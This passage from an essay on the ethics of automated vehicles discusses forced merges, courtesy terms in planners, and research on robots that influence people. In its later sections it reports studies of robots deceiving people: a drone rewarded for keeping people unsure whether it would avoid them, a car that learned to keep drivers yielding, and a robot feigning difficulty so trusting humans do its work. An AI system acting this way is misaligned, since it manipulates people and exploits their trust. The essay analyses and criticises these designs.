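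Fletcher (1986), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, traced reciprocity to Kantian principles and the rival paradigm to utilitarian ones. Reciprocity is a theory about who pays for injuries, so it has to be stretched somewhat to cover a two-second delay. Still, it explains quite well why drivers forgive one another for merges like this, since a driver who brakes for someone else will later need another driver to do the same.

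A fleet of automated cars might not take part in this exchange. Suppose that in one month a fleet makes human drivers brake 1,000 times and brakes 1,000 times for human drivers who cut in. The delays roughly balance, at least for human drivers as a group. If the fleet brakes only 10 times for them, they give up time for its passengers and get almost none back. A fleet built to win every contest would create this imbalance by design. There is no sign of this in the robotaxi recordings discussed earlier, since drivers there left shorter gaps when cutting in front of a Waymo car than in front of other people.

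Human drivers also share the danger of a crash, which discourages them from pushing too hard. If the merging car is a robotaxi with a passenger, the passenger can be hurt, so the danger is still partly shared. If the robotaxi is empty, as on its way to a pickup, the driver behind bears nearly all the risk of injury.

The car itself also has nothing to fear, which WardsAuto's *Autonomous cars will need ethics, morals and NASCAR mode* treats as an advantage. The column calls for self-driving cars in big cities to play chicken with aggressive drivers and occasionally scrape against conventional taxis, as a reminder that robots feel no "fear or pain". The side that cannot be frightened tends to win such contests. But a car's willingness to risk a crash depends on the penalty its engineers attach to one, so a fearless fleet would be their choice.

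Reciprocity is hard to measure. Fletcher admits that deciding which risks offset each other takes judgement, and asks whether drivers and cyclists impose the same kind of risk. The driver behind has a weaker complaint than a cyclist would, because drivers can do to a robotaxi most of what it does to them.

Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, rejects Fletcher's principle altogether. Slavny thinks it matters more which side could have avoided the risk and who benefits from the risky activity. Both count against the merge, because the car could have waited, while the driver behind could do little except brake, and the passenger and the company got the benefit. The same reasoning would count just as much against a human driver who made the same merge, which is a harsh judgement on something so common. The disagreement with Fletcher shrinks if we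 look at many merges instead of one, because drivers who take turns also share the benefits.

Reciprocity seems the most convincing of these ways to judge the merge, because it explains why people tolerate some pushing but not an unlimited amount. The merge hardly wrongs the driver behind if the car belongs to a fleet that gives way about as often as it makes others give way, but it does wrong them if the fleet never gives way, even though the merge would look the same to them. Any fair complaint they have is mostly about the company's policy.

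### Agreeing to ordinary traffic

The passenger chose to ride in a self-driving car, but the driver behind, who has to make room for it, never consented to the merge. This matters because consent can make an otherwise wrong action permissible, as Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues note. But human drivers don't ask for consent before they merge either, and one could reply that anyone who uses a public road accepts the ordinary interactions that come with it. Fletcher describes reciprocity in similar terms, as a "strategy of waiver" in which people give up some security to take part in a riskier activity.

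The dispute is then about what counts as ordinary. Traffic codes generally require a driver who changes lanes to give way to vehicles already in the lane, yet drivers brake for merging cars every day. The Wall Street Journal's *How Will Self Driving Cars Learn to Make Life and Death Choices* (2024) describes driving rules from Mobileye, a maker of driving software, under which cars should wait to be given right of way, not take it aggressively. The forced merge seems to break that rule, but the article also reports that the software allows different driving styles, so a sports car might drive more aggressively than a minivan. The driver behind can hardly have agreed to a style that the manufacturer chose to suit its brand.

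Experts give designers some room to depart from formal rules. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, interviewed 18 specialists about a car stuck behind a slow cyclist. Its passenger could reach an important meeting on time if the car kept up its speed. The oncoming lane was empty, but solid double yellow lines prohibited overtaking. The specialists consistently put safety first but were flexible about following the letter of the law. Saving ten seconds by making someone else worse off would be a fairly weak reason for similar flexibility in a merge. The interviews were with researchers and people in industry, so they don't show what other road users have accepted.

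A large fleet could also change what is ordinary. If thousands of cars forced merges every day, drivers would come to expect it, and the company could then claim that anyone on the road had accepted it. This would be circular, because the company would be creating the practice it cites as permission. "Algorithms become policy," as The Conversation puts it, and the engineers who write them would be deciding what everyone else has agreed to. To avoid this, we need a standard that the fleet did not set, such as what drivers tolerated from one another before it arrived, or a rule from a public authority.

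### The same merge with different facts

Suppose the road is nearly empty and the car could merge behind the driver just one second later. Merging ahead now saves the passenger one second but still delays the driver by two, so the argument from total benefit counts against it. The defence that dense traffic requires the merge no longer applies. Drivers don't normally accept being cut off when the road is open, so reciprocity and implied consent don't justify the merge either. On every argument, then, this merge wrongs the driver, though only slightly.

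An ambulance with a patient on board shifts the balance the other way. Ten seconds might matter a great deal to the patient, so the total benefit is much larger. The ambulance still uses the driver's wish not to crash, but this objection now seems too weak to decide the matter. Reciprocity supports the merge, since anyone might need an ambulance one day. Consent is also easier to presume, because the law already requires drivers to make way for a siren. A patient in an unmarked robotaxi would have the same need, but the driver behind could not know that.

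Even when a forced merge is justified, the driver behind may be owed compensation. Fletcher discusses a 1910 case in which a captain kept a ship tied to someone else's dock during a storm. The court agreed that this was reasonable but still made the ship's owner pay about $500 for damage to the dock. By the same reasoning, an ambulance may be right to force its way in, but the driver behind should not have to pay for a dented bumper.

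If the driver behind is anxious, or elderly and slow to react, they may brake much harder than necessary and stay shaken for the rest of the trip. A crash is also more likely with such a driver, and even a small chance of one can make merging ahead a bad choice for the robot itself. The harms could easily outweigh the benefits of the merge, but only if the count includes more than the two lost seconds. A gap that only pressures a confident driver may also force an anxious one, who has fewer acceptable ways to respond.

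The appeal to reciprocity fails most clearly when the driver behind never cuts in front of others. That driver has to give way and gets little in return, even if the fleet gives way to human drivers as a group. Implied consent is also weaker for an elderly person who needs a car to buy food, because they can't realistically avoid the road. The company can at least say that it treats everyone alike if its car merges in front of such a driver by chance, but not if the car's planner tests the drivers nearby and merges ahead of whoever seems least likely to resist.

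## A car that counts the inconvenience it causes

The most direct way to fix the selfish planner is to include the driver's loss in what it optimises. Liting Sun, Dragan and two co-authors developed a way to do this in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*. In their view, a selfish objective did little damage while cars only kept out of everyone's way, but it matters much more once a car can exploit people's reactions.

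### A price on the driver's loss

The courteous planner minimises a cost, which is the same as maximising a reward with the sign reversed. For each plan *a*, it first predicts the driver's best response, as the 2016 planner does. Let C(*a*) be what the plan then costs the robot in delay, discomfort and danger, L(*a*) what it costs the driver, and L₀ what the driver's cost would have been in a baseline situation. The planner chooses the plan with the lowest

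C(*a*) + *w* × max(0, L(*a*) − L₀).

The second part is the courtesy term. The designer chooses the weight *w*, and setting it to zero brings back the selfish planner.

Suppose the robot's cost is 4 if it merges ahead of the driver and 7 if it merges behind. Merging ahead also adds 6 to the driver's cost, while merging behind adds nothing.

| Weight *w* | Total for merging ahead | Total for merging behind | Robot's choice |
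|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 7 | Ahead |
| 0.25 | 5.5 | 7 | Ahead |
| 0.5 | 7 | 7 | Either |
| 1 | 10 | 7 | Behind |

Merging ahead has a total of 4 + 6*w*, so the car waits once *w* exceeds 0.5. This threshold is the car's saving from pushing in (3) divided by the driver's loss (6).

The courtesy term therefore counts against pushing in, but a large enough time saving will always outweigh it. In the merge discussed earlier, the passenger gained ten seconds and the driver behind lost two. If only seconds counted, the car would wait only if its weight on the driver's time were above 5. With a weight of 1, which values the driver's time as much as the passenger's, it would still force the merge. A courtesy term therefore does not guarantee the right that some drivers may think they have not to brake for a stranger's convenience.

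Because of the cut-off at zero, the car is penalized for leaving the driver worse off than the baseline but not rewarded for leaving them better off. Sun and colleagues justify this with prospect theory, a psychological account of choice in which people weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. They add that penalizing the car for all of the driver's inconvenience would make it too cautious, since the driver would have had some of it anyway.

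Neither reason is fully convincing. Prospect theory would support giving help less weight than harm, but not ignoring it. The baseline cost L₀ is the same for every plan, so subtracting it doesn't by itself change how the plans rank. The baseline affects the car's behaviour only if some plan would leave the driver better off than the baseline, because the cut-off applies only in that case.

A moral reason for the cut-off seems stronger. Most people probably think that strangers on the road should not make things worse for one another, but do not owe one another favours. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, build the same asymmetry into a general definition of harm. They measure how much worse off an action leaves a person than some default action would have, and count the harm as zero if the person is better off. When comparing possible actions, they multiply this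 harm by a weight and subtract it.

The main example is a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Another cures 80% and kills 20%, so 80% also survive. But half of the patients it kills, or 10% of all patients, would have recovered without it. A doctor who gives extra weight to harm will choose the first treatment.

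Richens and colleagues apply the cut-off to each possible outcome before averaging, so one patient's good luck cannot cancel another's bad luck. The order doesn't matter for the 2018 car planner, which considers only the driver's single predicted response, but it would matter for a planner that allowed for several. Suppose a manoeuvre is equally likely to leave a driver 2 better off or 2 worse off. Averaging first gives a harm of 0, while applying the cut-off first gives 1, so only the second method penalises the car for the risk it imposes on the driver.

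### Three baselines

Sun and colleagues try three versions of the situation with which they compare the driver's outcome:

- **Robot absent.** The driver has the road without the robot car.
- **Robot fully helpful.** The robot car does whatever is best for the driver, such as braking to let them in or blocking someone else.
- **Robot carrying on as before.** The robot car keeps doing what it was just doing, such as holding its speed.

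They consider the first very generous to the driver. They also doubt that the second is fair, because the robot car may have a passenger with needs of their own.

The choice of baseline makes no difference in an ordinary lane change, because the driver behind would have kept their speed under all three. It matters when a driver wants to turn right and the robot car is approaching from their left, going straight on. If the robot were absent or fully helpful, the driver could turn at once, so having to wait counts as a loss. With either of these baselines, the courteous car in the simulation braked and let the driver go first. Under the third baseline, the robot carries on as before and the driver has to slow down, so the wait is already included. With this baseline, the car went first and its courtesy penalty was zero. Braking would have left the driver better off than the baseline, but the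 planner doesn't reward that.

Raising the weight would not have changed this, since any weight multiplied by zero is zero. A designer could advertise a car with a very large courtesy weight that never slowed down for a turning driver. Choosing a baseline is therefore a moral decision about what the driver is owed.

With the fully helpful baseline, the cut-off never applies, because no plan can leave the driver better off than the plan that is best for them. The planner then behaves as if it added the driver's whole cost, multiplied by *w*, to its own. When *w* is 1, this is the same adding up of seconds that raised the problem of who bears the losses. With the third baseline, the formula works more like a rule against making people worse off.

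The third baseline looks sensible in both cases so far. It protects a driver already in the lane, and it gives a car going straight on priority over one that is turning, much as traffic codes usually do. But it works poorly if the robot was already behaving badly. If the car had been tailgating someone, more tailgating would count as carrying on, and the car would incur no penalty for the fright it caused. The planner also recalculates the baseline every tenth of a second, so a car that had begun to steer across the line could treat the rest of the manoeuvre as carrying on.

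Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, also define harm by comparison with a default, and they regard disagreement about the default as a feature of their definition. In one of their examples, a hospital's AI system misses an operable tumour and the patient dies. The family compares this with what a human doctor would probably have found. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy overall, so the only fair comparison is with other outcomes under that policy. The mathematics works with either comparison. A robotaxi company could argue, as the hospital does, that the driver behind should compare their trip with normal traffic in a city that has robotaxis.

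The baseline suggested earlier, the same merge with a human driver, would penalize the car only for merging more aggressively than people did before the fleet arrived.

### What the courteous car does in simulation

Sun and colleagues tested the planner on a simulated road at one-tenth scale. The car planned one second ahead, and the "human" driver was a program whose objective function was available to the car.

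In the first lane change, both cars started at 0.85 metres per second. The selfish car merged into a small gap, and the driver behind braked. When courtesy was given some weight, the car left a larger gap and the driver avoided braking hard. With the highest weight, it still merged ahead but left enough room for the driver to keep their speed. When both cars started at 0.9 metres per second, the selfish car accelerated and cut in, while the courteous one slowed down and merged behind. In the left-turn scenario, the selfish car turned immediately across the path of an oncoming driver, who had to brake. The courteous car waited in the middle of the intersection until the driver had passed.

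These runs show that the formula works as intended when the robot knows what the driver wants. No real person was driving, so the runs don't show whether a person would feel less pushed around.

A courteous car does not have to make an encounter longer. In *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020) simulated a car entering a roundabout while another was already in it. A car optimised only for courtesy kept an average distance of 10.26 metres from the other, compared with 8.74 metres for a selfish one, and the encounter was slightly shorter, at 4.38 seconds against 4.63. If the courteous car started ahead, it sped up and got out of the way.

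Wang and colleagues define courtesy differently. They predict how likely the other driver is to make each possible movement, with and without the robot car present, and penalise the difference. This avoids having to decide whether a change is good or bad for the driver, but a car would also score worse for doing someone a favour that changed what they did.

### How much weight the driver should get

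One way to choose the weight is to copy human drivers. Sun and colleagues used 100 of 153 recorded left lane changes on Interstate 80 near Emeryville, California, to learn a cost function by inverse reinforcement learning. They learned one version with only selfish terms (speed, comfort, distance to the target lane and closeness to other cars) and another with the courtesy term added, and compared both with the remaining 53 lane changes. The version with courtesy produced paths closer to the ones people had driven and left larger gaps for the driver behind.

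An extra term will generally improve the fit to the data used for learning, so the result on the 53 new lane changes matters more. It is reasonable evidence that people leave more room than a purely selfish model predicts, but weaker evidence that they do so out of consideration, because leaving room also protects the merging driver from being hit from behind. Both versions had a term for closeness to other cars, but such a simple term may not fully capture the driver's interest in avoiding a collision.

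The learned courtesy weight was about 98,900, with the weight on distance to the target lane set at 1. This does not mean that drivers are exceptionally considerate, because the number depends on the units of each term and on what else is in the model. When the researchers added courtesy, the learned weight on speed fell from 20,800 to 196 and the weight on smooth acceleration rose from 580 to 67,000. Another manufacturer therefore could not simply copy the courtesy weight into its own planner.

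Copying people also requires choosing which people to copy. Wang and colleagues estimated how much of the time courtesy was the main influence on drivers at three roundabouts. For drivers entering, the figure was 49% at an American roundabout with stop signs, 31% at an American one with yield signs and 14.4% at a German one with yield signs. It was 43% for drivers already inside the roundabout with stop signs, even though they had the right of way.

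Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between the countries to culture. That seems premature, because the two roundabouts with yield signs contributed only 25 and 26 pairs of cars, and differences in their layout or traffic could explain the gap. The 49% is also hard to interpret, because drivers have to halt at a stop sign, and a method that uses only their movements may count obeying the sign as courtesy. Still, the figures are a reason to doubt that a weight learned at one junction will suit another.

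Asking people what they want may give a different answer from watching them drive. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) ran a representative survey in Germany that asked participants to choose manoeuvres for automated cars in pictures of everyday traffic. Participants were willing to take risks themselves for the benefit of other road users. The survey tested risk rather than inconvenience, and participants gave up nothing by choosing a manoeuvre on a screen. Still, a designer who followed it might well build a more considerate car than one who copied the driving at the German roundabout.

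Sun and colleagues admit that the weight is hard to set. They also question whether it should be learned from human driving at all, since people may not drive the way we want the car to. They suggest setting it above the human level, particularly when the car has no passenger, which fits the earlier worry about empty robotaxis. The weight probably has an upper limit too. In simulated route choice, *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (2026) found that too much weight on other people's delay made overall travel times worse.

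### A loss that the car cannot see

Even with the right weight, the car has to know how much its merge inconveniences the driver behind. *SocialDriveGen* (2025) points out that drivers generally can't observe one another's goals, so they can realistically consider only other people's safety and comfort, which they can infer. A courtesy term has the same limitation, since it can include the driver's hard braking but not the fact that she is late for dialysis.

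Remy, Chang and Leung (2026), in *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions*, object more broadly to planners that weigh other people's welfare. Inferring what people want is an unsolved problem, especially with several drivers at once. People also want a mixture of things, and the usual methods assume that they pursue it almost optimally. The paper proposes measuring who adjusts instead. If everyone drove as they wished, some cars would collide, so someone has to adjust, and the paper's model estimates how people divide up the adjusting. In a forced merge, the driver behind would do nearly all of it, and an observer could see this without knowing how much a two-second delay mattered to that driver.

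Remy and colleagues trained and tested the model on five minutes of recorded traffic at one intersection. In one episode, the model assigned more of the adjusting to the car that had arrived later, which matches the usual sense of whose turn it is. But the method needs an assumption about what people want, and the researchers assumed that every driver wanted to go at 10 metres per second, the highest speed in the scene. Like the recordings from Interstate 80, the results describe how people share the burden rather than how they should.

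### Courtesy at a third driver's expense

The 2018 planner counts the inconvenience to only one driver. Suppose that, in the invented merge, a third car is following the robot in the robot's lane, and that slowing down to merge behind the first driver adds 8 to the third car's cost. With a weight of 1 and a courtesy term for the first driver alone, the robot still merges behind, because that option totals 7 and merging ahead totals 10. This spares the first driver a loss of 6 but imposes a loss of 8 on the third. If the courtesy term covered both drivers, merging behind would total 15 and the robot would merge ahead.

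Sun and colleagues also tested a case in which something blocked the robot car's lane on a two-way road, so it had to use the oncoming lane, where a human driver was approaching. The selfish car pulled out and made the driver brake, while the courteous one waited. When the researchers added another car behind the robot that might pull out first, a robot with a high enough weight on courtesy backed up to block that car until the human driver had passed.

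Sun and colleagues used the fully helpful baseline here, so the robot was penalised for any delay to the human driver that it could have prevented, including delay caused by a third car. That car was another automated agent, but the planner would block a person just as readily if the designers left them out of the courtesy term. They accept that the manoeuvre, which involves reversing towards a car behind, may not be practical on a real road.

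The natural fix is to include a courtesy term for everyone nearby, but this brings back the problem of adding up different people's losses. If ten cars are queuing behind the robot and each would lose 1, their total of 10 outweighs the 6 that a single driver loses by braking hard. Some people would accept this, and others would want to protect the driver with the largest loss. Giving each person a separate cut-off at zero at least stops the robot from offsetting harm to one driver with a favour to another. Sun and colleagues leave the matter open, noting that being courteous to everyone becomes difficult.

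### Counting everyone's risk

Tolksdorf and colleagues include all road users from the start, but they count collision risk rather than inconvenience. For each encounter, their planner separately estimates the risk to the automated car and the risk to the other road user, which can differ considerably. A car that overtakes through someone's blind spot and cuts in may calculate that it is safe, while the other driver, who did not see it coming, is much less able to predict what it will do.

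Besides the selfish planner and the one that averages everyone's risk, they tested an altruistic planner that minimises only other people's risk. The averaging planner, which they call collective, counts a unit of risk equally whoever bears it, so it avoids having to choose a weight. It also needs no baseline, because it counts total risk rather than an increase in risk.

The collective version made other people safer without giving up much speed. In the T-junction scenarios (547 of the 683 scenarios), it travelled about 1% less far on average than the selfish version. The altruistic version travelled between 2% and 11% less far. It also took on much more risk, but didn't consistently make others much safer than the collective version did. This is some evidence against designing a car that ignores its own passenger.

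The collective car sometimes drove assertively. In one merging scenario, it accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its path well. When they were less certain, it slowed down and merged into a larger gap further back. Pushing in only when other drivers expect it seems better than pushing in whenever possible. However, the researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, and real cars would need a way to estimate it.

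None of this counts the delay and fright that a forced merge causes other drivers. The simulated vehicles did not react to the car. Even if they had, a driver who braked hard and stopped in time would have added to the collision risk only through the chance of failing to stop. Collective planning shares danger more fairly, but it would still need a courtesy term to account for delay and fright.

### Why a safety limit does not cap inconvenience

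Engineers can also limit which plans a robot may consider. *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, 2024) describes a robot that may exploit its influence on people only while it can still avoid a collision. The robot predicts a range of responses to its plan and looks for actions that will get it to its goal safely under any reasonably likely response. This is more cautious than planning for a single best response, as the 2016 planner does, but less cautious than planning for anything a person could physically do.

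In the simulated test, a robot arm and a human arm reached for two mugs and two bottles on a table. The simulated person always tried to take a different kind of object than the robot did, so the robot could make the person switch to a mug by reaching for a bottle. Pandya and colleagues ran 1,000 trials with each method.

| How the robot stays safe | Trials with a collision | Average time to finish |
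|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 28.5% | 3.5 s |
| Prepares for any possible movement | 1.4% | 2.6 s |
| Predicts the person but ignores its own influence | 1.5% | 2.5 s |
| Uses influence only with a safe way out | 1.9% | 1.9 s |

The robot that used its influence finished about a quarter faster than the other safe methods, and its slightly higher collision rate could be due to chance. It did about as well with a stubborn person who never switched objects. With a person who deliberately went for whichever object the robot seemed to be heading for, collisions rose to 3.8%, so the limit depends on the predictions being roughly right.

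In one run, the person was reaching for the blue bottle but switched to the yellow mug after 1.2 seconds because the robot was taking the bottle. The run counts as a success because the robot finished early and nobody collided. If the person had really wanted the bottle, their disappointment would not have changed the results. In the earlier notation, the robot minimises C(*a*) over the plans that leave a safe way out, and the person's cost L(*a*) does not appear.

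Suppose an autonomous car moves in well ahead of a driver doing 100 km/h and gradually slows them to 50. The driver has plenty of room throughout, so a safety limit need not rule this out, even if it delays them by several minutes. The car's planner still chooses whichever permitted plan is best for the car, so it has the same incentive to make people give way as it would without the limit. A stricter limit would reduce inconvenience only where the inconvenience is also dangerous, as with sudden braking.

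A courtesy term has the opposite weakness. It discourages every kind of loss that it counts, but a large enough saving for the robot could pay for a dangerous merge. Designers could therefore use both, and add a ceiling on the driver's loss. The planner would minimise

C(*a*) + *w* × max(0, L(*a*) − L₀)

over plans that leave a safe way out and keep L(*a*) − L₀ below some maximum. A ceiling of 5 would rule out merging ahead in the invented example, where the driver loses 6, however much the robot stood to save. A ceiling of one second would also prevent the merge that costs the driver two seconds and saves the passenger ten.

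A ceiling on how much the car may inconvenience a driver comes closer to giving that driver a right, but it will sometimes leave the car stuck when only a more forceful maneuver would get it moving. The ceiling also has to apply to something the car can measure. How hard the driver behind must brake is more practical than how annoyed they are, and regulators can check it too.

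## What happens when people meet the same pushy robot many times

A limit on the driver's loss applies to one merge at a time. But a commuter may meet cars from the same fleet every morning, and after a few weeks will have some idea of how they behave. The 2016 planner doesn't account for this learning, so it predicts the same braking at the hundredth merge as at the first.

### Drivers who learned to stop giving way

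Sagheb and colleagues tested how long that prediction holds, in a study first published as *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*. Forty-five people took part online and ten in person. Each met a simulated automated car 36 times, split equally between a highway, an intersection and a roundabout. The in-person participants drove with a steering wheel and pedals. The online participants watched an animation of the start of each encounter, then chose from a menu whether to yield or try to pass.

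The car's task was to slow people down. It was programmed with a model in which people tried to maximise the score on their screen, which rose with their speed and fell by 100 points if they crashed. The car lost only 10 points for a crash, so under this model it was reasonable to expect the person to back down.

Participants often yielded to the car at first, but by the end the online participants passed it significantly more often (Z = −5.798, p < 0.001). The change was clear on the highway and at the intersection but not at the roundabout (p = 0.248), where they had rarely yielded even at first, perhaps because they thought they had right of way. In all three settings, the in-person drivers got significantly further along the road in their last encounter than in their first.

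The two parts of the study agree, although choosing "pass" from a menu is not much like driving and ten drivers is a small group. The in-person drivers had practised without any automated cars until they consistently reached expert-level scores, so general improvement at the simulator probably does not explain the result.

Sagheb and colleagues blame the car's fixed model of human drivers. The car kept making the moves that had worked at the start, while people learned to ignore them or steer around them. The drivers certainly got better at the game, in which the car was making them lose points, but nobody measured whether they also got angrier.

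### A planner that expects people to change

The remedy that Sagheb and colleagues propose is a human model that can itself change. Let *s* be the positions and speeds of the two cars, *a* the robot's action and *h* the person's. Let *z* be the person's current strategy, such as driving defensively, and φ the rule by which they switch strategies. The model is then

*h* = π(*s*, *z*)

next *z* = *f*(*s*, *a*, *h*, *z*, φ)

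next φ = *k*(*s*, *a*, *h*, φ).

When a driver turns cautious after a car cuts in, *z* has changed. If that driver later starts responding to cut-ins by speeding up to close the gap, φ has changed. Some earlier planners tracked *z* but kept φ fixed.

The robot can see *s* but has to infer *z* and φ from what the person does, so it keeps probabilities for them and updates these with each observation. It then looks for the actions that bring the most reward over the whole series of encounters. It may therefore skip a merge today if merging again would teach the driver to resist tomorrow. Exact solutions can be computed only for small problems, so engineers have to approximate.

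Sagheb and colleagues first tested the long-term planner on a simulated driver. This driver normally responded to the car's moves, but became aggressive and moved first if the car had merged in front of it in more than three of the last six encounters. A crash made the driver defensive again. Over 100 encounters, the long-term planner slowed this driver more than the older planner did and had fewer collisions.

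The planner had an advantage in this simulation because its model already contained the two roles the driver switched between. The simulation is also not evidence that real people turn aggressive when cars keep cutting in, because the researchers programmed the driver to react that way.

### A drone that kept people guessing

Sagheb and colleagues tested a simpler version of the planner on a real drone. Eleven people walked back and forth across a room, fetching blocks to build a tower, while the drone flew across their path. Each person met two versions of the drone, 25 times each. Both versions earned reward for flying forward quickly and lost reward for collisions. The ordinary version used the leader-follower game and always backed off once the person came within a certain distance.

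The modified version earned an additional reward of

λ × H(*b*),

where *b* is the drone's estimate of what the person believes about its aims, H is entropy, the same measure of uncertainty as before, and λ sets how much the uncertainty counts. The car that probed for distracted drivers earned reward for reducing its own uncertainty about a person. This drone earned reward for increasing a person's uncertainty about the drone, in particular about whether it was trying to avoid a collision. In practice, it switched at random between backing off early and holding its course until the person was close.

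The modified, unpredictable drone spent significantly less time reversing than the ordinary one, which Sagheb and colleagues take to mean that more people gave way. That is plausible, but reversing time measures the drone's behavior, not the people's. A drone that sometimes lets people come closer before it backs off might reverse less even if they walked exactly as before. It is also unclear whether the ordinary drone lost influence over time. It reversed for longer in the last eight encounters than in the first eight, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.09). The evidence that the modified drone gave way less is therefore stronger than the evidence that it kept an influence the ordinary drone lost.

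The original paper acknowledges that such robots may mislead people to keep their influence. Randomness alone is not necessarily deceptive. A footballer who picks a side at random for a penalty kick deceives nobody, and someone who knew the drone's rule would still have to guess which distance it would use next.

But the planner earned the extra reward by making people unsure whether the drone had a penalty for collisions, even though it always had one. Anyone who stepped back because they suspected that the drone might not avoid hitting them was acting on an unfounded doubt that the drone had encouraged. By the earlier test this is manipulation, since a person who knew that the drone was about to back off would have kept walking.

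### A car that twenty drivers could not learn to beat

Twenty people in a driving simulator met three versions of an automated car. Each driver met each version 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection, for a total of 180 encounters per driver. One version used the fixed human model, another used the same model but added random noise to the car's actions, and the third used the full long-term planner. All three had the same task reward as the car in the first study.

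All three cars slowed people down at the start. By the end, drivers had found ways to avoid being held up by the fixed-model and noisy cars. With the long-term planner, they made significantly less progress than with either of the other cars, both at the intersection and on the highway. The long-term planner also had fewer collisions than the other two cars at the intersection, but on the highway it had about as many as the noisy car. Sagheb and colleagues suggest that the settings differed because people have clearer expectations about who goes first at an intersection, whereas on the highway they could keep weaving between lanes to get past.

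In ratings given after each version, the drivers found the long-term car harder to predict than the other two and felt that they had changed their own driving more because of it.

Unlike the drone, this car earned no extra reward for keeping people uncertain. Its planner optimized only for slowing the driver over many encounters, yet drivers still found the car hard to predict. Random variation alone was not enough to produce this effect, since drivers rated the noisy car as easier to predict. An engineer who would never reward a car for confusing people could therefore still end up with one that confuses them, by rewarding lasting influence.

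### Regulating influence or entrenching it

The result was mostly a loss for the drivers, though Sagheb and colleagues describe it as better regulation of the robot's influence. Apart from collisions, every gain for the car made the drivers worse off. In the first study, learning was the drivers' only protection, and it worked reasonably well. The long-term planner is designed to anticipate that learning, and in the final study it removed most of the protection.

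An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a driver meets the same kind of car 100 times and loses 6 units each time they let it merge. If drivers stop giving way after 10 merges, each loses 60 units in total. If a better planner keeps them giving way for 80 merges, each loses 480. The loss per merge is the same in both cases, so a limit on it would not distinguish between them.

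The best defence of lasting influence is that it is sometimes needed for a good purpose. The paper's example is an aggressive driver who speeds, and a car that slows such a driver only the first few times won't protect anyone for long. That seems right, but the reward in the experiments had no speed limit and favoured slowing even a driver who was already crawling. The studies therefore tested whether a car can keep obstructing people, not whether it can keep them within the law.

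Drivers also benefited from the lower number of collisions at the intersection, since they lost 100 points for a crash, and a crash on a real road would be far worse. But the long-term car was safer only than two other cars that were also designed to slow people down. The study did not include a car that gave way when it should and otherwise left other drivers alone. Such a car might have had even fewer collisions, and the drivers would have lost less time.

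None of this is an argument against the long-term model itself. An engineer could give the same planner a courtesy term, and it would then total a driver's losses over all their encounters and could predict when repeated merges were about to provoke someone. A planner with a fixed human model can do neither. Whether the new framework regulates influence or entrenches it depends on the reward, which in these experiments gave the driver's time a negative value.

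### Misleading people who trust the robot

In the driving studies, people's ability to learn worked against the robot. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) shows how a robot can benefit from that ability instead. The paper's robot has access to both its own objective and the person's, while the person has to infer the robot's objective by watching it. The paper calls a person trusting if they assume that the robot is just doing its job and not acting to influence what they believe.

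The main example is a robot and a person setting a table over two rounds. In each round, either the robot or the person can bring up to two plates. Each wants as many plates on the table as possible but would rather the other carried them. The robot loses 0.2*n*² points for carrying *n* plates in a round, and the person loses 0.25*n*². At the end, both gain one point for every plate on the table.

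| What the person assumes | Robot brings | Person brings | Robot's reward | Person's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the robot's true costs | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Trusts the robot's behaviour | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

If the person knows that carrying takes the robot little effort, the robot brings all four plates. With a trusting person, it does better by bringing only one. The person thinks a robot that found carrying easy would have brought two, so they conclude that this robot finds it hard and fetch the next two plates themselves. The robot gains 0.4, the person loses 2, and the table ends up with three plates instead of four.

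Being more suspicious would sometimes protect a person. If they were fairly confident from the start that carrying was easy for the robot, and knew it had a reason to pretend otherwise, a single plate would not change their mind, and the robot's best plan was again to bring all four. But if they began with no idea how hard carrying was for the robot, even a perfectly rational person ended up carrying plates. Suspicion therefore helps only people who already know something about the robot, and drivers and pedestrians often won't.

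Misleading a person can sometimes benefit them. Losey and Sadigh also simulated a robot and a person pushing a table towards a goal. The robot first pushed the table the wrong way, which convinced the simulated person that it cared little about the goal, so the person took over. Both did better as a result, on a measure that combined the effort of pushing with how far from the goal the table ended up. But if the simulated person did not learn from the robot's actions, the wrong-way pushes could waste effort, and the robot sometimes did worse than one that did not try to mislead.

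In a small study, ten volunteers used a keyboard to help a virtual robot balance a pole on a cart. One version of the robot always helped. The other began by tipping the pole over, to get the person to do more of the work. With that version, people spent significantly more of the time controlling the cart, but the pole was upright for less of the time. They rated their understanding of the two robots about the same, at 5.45 out of 7 for the helpful one and 5.05 for the other. Yet they were much less inclined to agree that the robot that tipped the pole had the goal of keeping it upright, even though it did.

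Losey and Sadigh conclude that the robot misled people. The participants' answers support this, but not quite as strongly as they seem to. The score combined answers to two statements, one that the robot's goal was to keep the pole upright and one, counted in reverse, that its objective differed from the participant's. The robot also aimed to get the person more involved, so people who sensed a difference were partly right. They could not easily tell that the robot was tipping the pole for their benefit, or at least to get them more involved.

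A robot can reasonably hold back help during stroke rehabilitation. Patients can come to rely on a robot that helps too much, and one that does a little less might get them to exercise. A therapist could tell the patient beforehand that the robot will sometimes hold back, and the patient could agree to it. A driver who meets an automated car in traffic gets no such warning or chance to agree, and a car that feigned difficulty so that others would make room would be taking advantage of their goodwill.

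### Punishing drivers who push first

The car built by Cooper and colleagues pushes back only against drivers who have taken its turn. In their online game, a person and a self-driving car approach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends, and whichever starts closer has the right of way. Each participant played 20 rounds and earned 13 cents a round, minus a cent for every two seconds they took to cross.

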